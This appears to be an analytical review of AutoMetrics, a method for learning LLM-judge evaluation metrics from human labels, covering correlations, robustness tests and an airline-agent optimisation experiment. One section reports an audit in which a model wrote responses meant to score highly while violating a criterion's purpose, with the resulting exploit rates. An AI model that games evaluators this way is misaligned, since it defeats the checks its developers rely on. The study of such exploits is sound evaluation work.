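AutoMetrics learns from human labels, but the holistic judge and DnA-Eval don't. The main comparison therefore can't tell a developer whether the benefit comes from the labels or from splitting quality into several metrics. A better control is a single judge whose prompt a program has optimised on the same labels. AutoMetrics generates one such judge in every run, and Ryan and colleagues report in an appendix how well it does alone. The table sets it beside the combination of five generated metrics, both with Qwen3-32B, assuming that the two experiments used the same held-out outputs:

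| Dataset | One judge with an optimised prompt | Five generated metrics |
|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.243 ± 0.13 | 0.276 ± 0.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.309 ± 0.02 | 0.308 ± 0.01 |
| EvalGen | 0.216 ± 0.17 | 0.503 ± 0.03 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.153 ± 0.03 | 0.132 ± 0.00 |
| CoGym | 0.518 ± 0.27 | 0.433 ± 0.04 |

The combination is far better than the single judge on EvalGen. On the other four datasets, the single judge averages 0.306 and the combination 0.287, so most of the benefit there could come from the labels. The combination is still much more consistent, with the single judge's intervals over five times as wide on average. This matters because a developer normally builds an evaluator only once. A developer who can make several attempts, and has enough labels to choose between them, might do as well with a single judge using an optimised prompt, which also costs less to run.

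The holistic judge on EvalGen may be at a further disadvantage because it can answer only 0 or 1, which leaves many pairs tied. Suppose half the descriptions are good, and that good ones average one standard deviation higher than bad ones on an underlying score. The plain formula for τ gives 0.26 for the full score and 0.19 for a yes-or-no version of it. τ-b, which corrects for ties, gives 0.37 and 0.38. So the choice of formula could explain part of AutoMetrics' lead on this dataset.

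### What these correlations mean for single outputs

With Qwen3-32B, τ ranges from about 0.15 for code suggestions to 0.38 for product descriptions. The table shows what those values would mean if ratings and scores both followed a normal distribution:

| | τ = 0.15 | τ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 58% | 69% |
| Typical error when predicting a rating | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Average rating of the top-scoring 10% of outputs | +0.41 | +0.99 |

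The last two rows are in standard deviations of the human ratings. Without any metric, the typical error would be 1.00, so a metric with a τ of 0.15 gives almost no information about a single output. Even a metric with a τ of 0.38 puts nearly a third of pairs in the wrong order. Neither metric is reliable enough to be a developer's only basis for deciding whether to send a particular travel plan.

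The product descriptions are labelled only good or bad, so their τ of 0.38 has to be interpreted separately. It means that, given one good and one bad description, the metric ranks the good one higher about 77% of the time if the figure is τ-b, or 88% if it comes from the plain formula.

Weak metrics are more useful for choosing among many outputs or comparing averages. Suppose a new prompt raises human ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, and the metric tracks this change as well as it tracks other differences in quality. At τ = 0.38, the metric's average would rise by about 0.17 of its own standard deviations. With 500 outputs from each prompt, that is 2.7 times the standard error, which is enough to detect. At τ = 0.15, reaching the same ratio would take about 2,900 outputs from each. But more outputs don't help if the metric's errors favour one prompt, for instance if the new prompt produces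 longer text and the judge scores longer text higher.

### Response to changes in quality

To test whether AutoMetrics responds to quality itself, Ryan and colleagues altered outputs and scored them again. For each dataset, a language model devised ways to make the outputs worse and applied them. The researchers also used a fixed set of edits that should not affect quality, such as rephrasing, reordering and replacing words with synonyms. They then computed two measures.

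*Sensitivity* is the share of degraded outputs that score lower than their originals:

sensitivity = (number of outputs with s_worse < s_original) / N.

*Stability* is 1 minus the average change in score after an edit that preserves quality:

stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ |s_original − s_same|.

Here N is the number of outputs in the test, and the scores are normalised. Take three made-up travel plans with scores between 0 and 1:

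| Plan | Original | Degraded | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Plans A and B score lower after degradation, while plan C scores higher, so sensitivity is 2/3. Plan B counts as much as plan A, even though plan B's score barely dropped. The rephrased versions differ from the originals by 0.05, 0.10 and 0, so stability is 0.95.

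A metric needs both high sensitivity and high stability. One that gave every output the same score would be perfectly stable but have zero sensitivity. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a sensitivity of 50% and a stability of 0.67, so a stability of 0.8 is only 0.13 above chance.

On SimpEval, HelpSteer2 and CoGym, AutoMetrics gave lower scores to between 81.0% and 97.8% of degraded outputs, depending on the dataset. Its stability was also above a random baseline on all three, by more than the confidence intervals. The holistic judge and DnA-Eval also did well, so this robustness seems to come from using a capable language model as the judge rather than from the regression.

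Detecting deliberate damage is easier than ranking real outputs. On the same three datasets, AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B puts only 66% to 68% of pairs of real outputs in the right order. Each degraded output has the same input as its original and contains a fault that a language model deliberately added, which another language model may find easy to spot. People's ratings often depend on subtler differences.

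Ryan and colleagues checked the altered outputs with one colleague who had no part in the project. The colleague rated 150 simplified sentences from SimpEval: 30 originals, 30 edited versions meant to be equally good, and 90 degraded versions. These ratings had a sensitivity of 0.8275 and a stability of 0.8000, which the researchers take as a sign that the alterations worked as intended. (No whole number out of 90 gives 0.8275. It fits 72 out of 87, so the calculation may have left out one original with its three degraded versions.)

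That conclusion is reasonable for the degraded sentences. The person rated about five in six of them lower than the originals, although with so few sentences the true share could be between about 73% and 89%. The remaining sixth may not have been worse in any way that mattered to a reader, so a metric that penalised every degraded sentence would not necessarily be better than one that missed a few.

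It is less clear that the supposedly neutral edits left quality unchanged. If the ratings were normalised to run from 0 to 1, a stability of 0.80 means the person's rating changed by a fifth of the scale on average. Either some edits did affect quality, or one person's ratings vary a lot from one sentence to the next. A second annotator, or the same annotator rating the originals twice, would help to show which.

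### Consistent scores and correct scores

An LLM judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their average scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with human ratings. Noisy labels can't explain these low correlations, because nine people rated every response and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Both models also scored too high, by 23 and 10 points on a 100-point scale.

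The judges in that study are much smaller than current ones, and the responses came from GPT-2, which is very weak by today's standards. The study still shows why a developer shouldn't accept a metric just because it gives the same answer twice.

AutoMetrics' stability test changes the output and leaves the judge's prompt alone. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do the opposite. They make trivial changes to the prompt, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and fit a model from educational testing:

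P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k))).

θ is the underlying quality of an output and stays the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply the scores separate better outputs from worse ones, and its own β_k, the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or higher.

Choi and colleagues compare a judge with people only after it passes two checks. First, outputs that receive the same score should vary in quality by about the same amount under every version of the prompt, with a coefficient of variation below 0.1. Second, at least 70% of the variance in the estimates of θ should reflect real differences between outputs rather than uncertainty. Running these checks first also makes sense for generated criteria, because if a typing error in a criterion changes the scores, the regression weight applies only to that exact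 wording.

Scores from generated criteria may be quite sensitive to how the criteria are worded. When Roy and colleagues paraphrased the criteria in PReMISE's first list, the new scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.60 with the old ones. The correlation was 0.70 for the best of the six sources of criteria they tested and 0.37 for Auto-Rubric.

### Improving an airline agent with learned metrics

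A metric that ranks ordinary outputs fairly well can still give poor results when used for optimisation, because optimisation selects for whatever raises the score. Ryan and colleagues tested this with the airline customer-service agent in τ-bench. A program can check whether the agent completed each task correctly, so they could compare the learned metric with the true reward.

The researchers used 25 of the benchmark's airline tasks for training and the other 25 for testing. From the labelled training runs, AutoMetrics produced these three metrics:

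| Metric | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Applying membership benefits correctly (rubric) | 0.080 |
| Passing a request to a human agent when appropriate (rubric) | 0.060 |
| Following airline policy (single criterion) | 0.057 |

Their weighted sum had a τ of 0.247 with the true outcomes, a weak relationship. The researchers then used GEPA, a program in which a language model rewrites an agent's instructions in response to feedback on earlier runs. One version of the experiment used the true reward as the target and another used the learned metrics, with 2,000 runs of the agent in each. These are the success rates on the 25 test tasks, averaged over five trials:

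| Agent | Success rate | Tasks out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.60 | 15 |
| Optimised for the true reward | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 17 |
| Optimised for the learned metrics | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 18 |

The improvement from 0.60 to 0.72 is statistically significant (p < 0.05). Ryan and colleagues conclude that AutoMetrics can "match or exceed" a verifiable reward. The data support "match" only in the sense that the experiment found no clear difference. The agent optimised on the learned metrics scored 0.04 higher than the one optimised on the true reward, or one more task in 25, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.15. The learned metrics could therefore be moderately worse than the true reward or considerably better. The interval for the agent optimised on the true reward also includes the starting score of 0.60, so this experiment doesn't firmly establish that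 the true reward helped at all, which makes it an easy standard to match.

All five trials use the same 25 test tasks, so the intervals don't cover how the result might vary with other tasks. If the trials repeated only the test and not the optimisation, the intervals also don't cover random variation in how GEPA rewrote the instructions.

An LLM judge can supply written feedback as well as a score, which is one likely reason a metric with a τ of 0.25 could be as useful as the true reward. A true reward of 0 shows only that the agent failed, whereas the judge's reasoning might include the specific mistake, such as giving a passenger the wrong baggage allowance. The rubrics also describe correct behaviour in detail, so GEPA could have improved the agent by adding those rules to its instructions. To separate these effects, a researcher could optimise the agent for the true reward while also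 giving GEPA the judge's written comments.

The test is also gentle, because rewriting instructions over 2,000 runs gives an agent fewer chances to find a metric's weaknesses than much longer training of the model itself would. The labels were objective successes and failures, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable metrics learned from people's opinions would be.

### How easily responses can exploit the criteria

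Roy and colleagues tested criteria under deliberate attack as part of a broader audit of PReMISE and five other sources. For each criterion, one model made 500 attempts to write a response that would score well while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored the responses from 0 to 10, and a third model, which didn't see the scores, decided which of the high-scoring responses were exploits. The *exploit rate* is

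(number of responses that score at least 7 and are exploits) / (number of attempts).

The table compares it with two other results from the audit. Krippendorff's α measures how far three judge models agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Accuracy is the share of human preferences that judges predict correctly with the criteria in their prompt. All figures are averages over four preference datasets:

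| Source of criteria | Agreement between judges (α) | Exploit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, first list | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected with human preferences | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
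| PReMISE, rewritten with agreement protected | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, rewritten for the lowest exploit rate | 0.488 | 29.9% | 64.8% |

No source scored best on every measure in the audit. Agreement between judges also did not predict security. Inverse CAI and AgentEval had similar agreement, but their exploit rates were 51.7% and 33.0%. Judges can agree on a score because they all make the same mistake. Auto-Rubric had the lowest exploit rate of the original sources and also the lowest agreement, but its criteria apply to so few prompts that the low rate may be weak evidence of how well they are written.

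The PReMISE rows are the most relevant to AutoMetrics, which selects its metrics by their correlation with human labels. In PReMISE, selecting criteria that predict human preferences raised accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered the exploit rate by only 3.2 points. Rewriting the criteria to close loopholes lowered the exploit rate by 10.4 points, with almost no change in accuracy or agreement. These results give little reason to expect that AutoMetrics' selection method makes its metrics much harder to exploit.

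The exact rates are uncertain. A majority of three human checkers confirmed 72.7% of the exploits that the third model had reported. If that share is the same before and after rewriting, the confirmed rate falls from about 34% to 26%. Stronger attackers might also find exploits that this one missed. The test attacks one criterion at a time, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to fool a weighted sum of five.

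A developer can also update the metric as the system changes. Iacob, Jovanović and Lane (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, improve agents and their evaluators together. In their experiments on Olympiad-level proofs, the evaluator writes its own rubric and is anchored to human grades. This evaluator beat fixed ones with a third as much search. The equivalent for AutoMetrics would be to optimise the system for a while, have people rate some of the new outputs, and refit the metrics with those ratings included. This would catch some exploits, because outputs that score well but get poor ratings would lower the weights of the metrics responsible.

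### Changing the judge model

Ryan and colleagues recommend running AutoMetrics again whenever a better model comes out, instead of replacing only the judge. They don't report how much worse metrics perform with a judge model other than the one that generated them.

Several parts of the evaluator depend on the judge model. AutoMetrics chooses rated examples and optimised prompts that work with a particular judge. A new judge may be harsher or use less of the scale, so the stored means and standard deviations will no longer standardise its scores correctly. It may also be better at some criteria than the old judge, which would change the best regression weights. One option that takes less work than rebuilding the evaluator is to keep the wording of all the candidate criteria, rescore the labelled outputs with the new judge, and repeat only the selection and regression. Nobody seems to have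 tested how much of the lost agreement with human judgement this would recover.

The question matters because both models in the main experiment are old. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen3-32B in 2025. The results themselves hint that a better judge reduces the benefit of AutoMetrics. On SimpEval, HelpSteer2 and EvalGen, the holistic judge is better with Qwen3-32B than with GPT-4o mini, and AutoMetrics' lead over it is smaller:

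| Dataset | Lead with GPT-4o mini | Lead with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| EvalGen | 0.173 | 0.110 |

RealHumanEval and CoGym go the other way, with larger leads for Qwen3-32B. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

More recent judges still differ from people in systematic ways. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement on graded criteria with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On all seven sets of texts with such criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the human label exactly between 39% and 55% of the time, while always guessing the same score would have matched it 60% of the time.

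These judges tend to score lower than people do, which is part of the problem, but human labels can easily correct this. Errors that all the judges share are harder to fix. Each company's more expensive model mostly repeated the cheaper models' mistakes, and when Rao and Callison-Burch passed uncertain cases to the more expensive models, accuracy rose by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge. Paying for a stronger judge therefore doesn't replace learning what the raters want.

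### Separate criteria with stronger judges

It is an open question whether a strong judge still benefits from separate criteria. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) notes a lack of systematic comparisons between holistic and structured judging across domains.

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), judges decided how well a reference text supported an answer. On some tasks, they were more accurate when they assessed the answer as a whole with a matched rubric than when they checked its claims separately. On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the holistic approach was more accurate with all four judge models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. It was also more accurate on QAMPARI, where answers are long lists, by 2 to 7 points. Checking the claims separately worked better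 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Most of the difference on ASQA came from partly supported answers. On these, the holistic approach led by 33 points with Gemini Flash Lite and by 14.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a stronger judge reduced the harm from splitting up the task but didn't remove it. This evidence is only indirect for AutoMetrics, which splits quality into criteria rather than answers into claims. The researchers also set the correct verdicts when they built the examples, whereas a developer using AutoMetrics wants to predict people's opinions.

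*RubricBench* (2026) tests judges comparing responses without a rubric, with a rubric the model wrote from the instructions, and with a rubric people wrote. The models' rubrics did persistently worse than the human ones, and more computation at judging time didn't eliminate the difference. This suggests that even a strong model lacks some information about what people want. AutoMetrics tries to supply that information through rated examples, which the models in this test didn't have when they wrote their rubrics.

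Another way to use a strong judge is to generate criteria only for the cases it gets wrong. *SESSE* (2026) runs a holistic judge on a development set, derives criteria from its errors and groups them into a reusable bank of questions. The judge then votes on each question separately, and the votes decide which response is better. On RewardBench, the method was competitive with fine-tuned evaluators. *SESSE* doesn't fit weights, but the same idea could work with a regression. The holistic judge's score would be one column in the table, and the criteria would have to predict what it misses. One-component PLS would be a poor choice for this because it ignores the overlap between metrics.

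No independent group appears to have published a replication of AutoMetrics. Ryan and colleagues have released their code, including the experiment scripts, so another team could rerun the experiments with a current judge. The most informative replication would use test sets of several hundred outputs and include a single judge optimised on the same labels. The researchers didn't run a formal user study. They report positive feedback from informal tests with AI developers, but that feedback doesn't show whether the metrics lead developers to build systems that people rate more highly.
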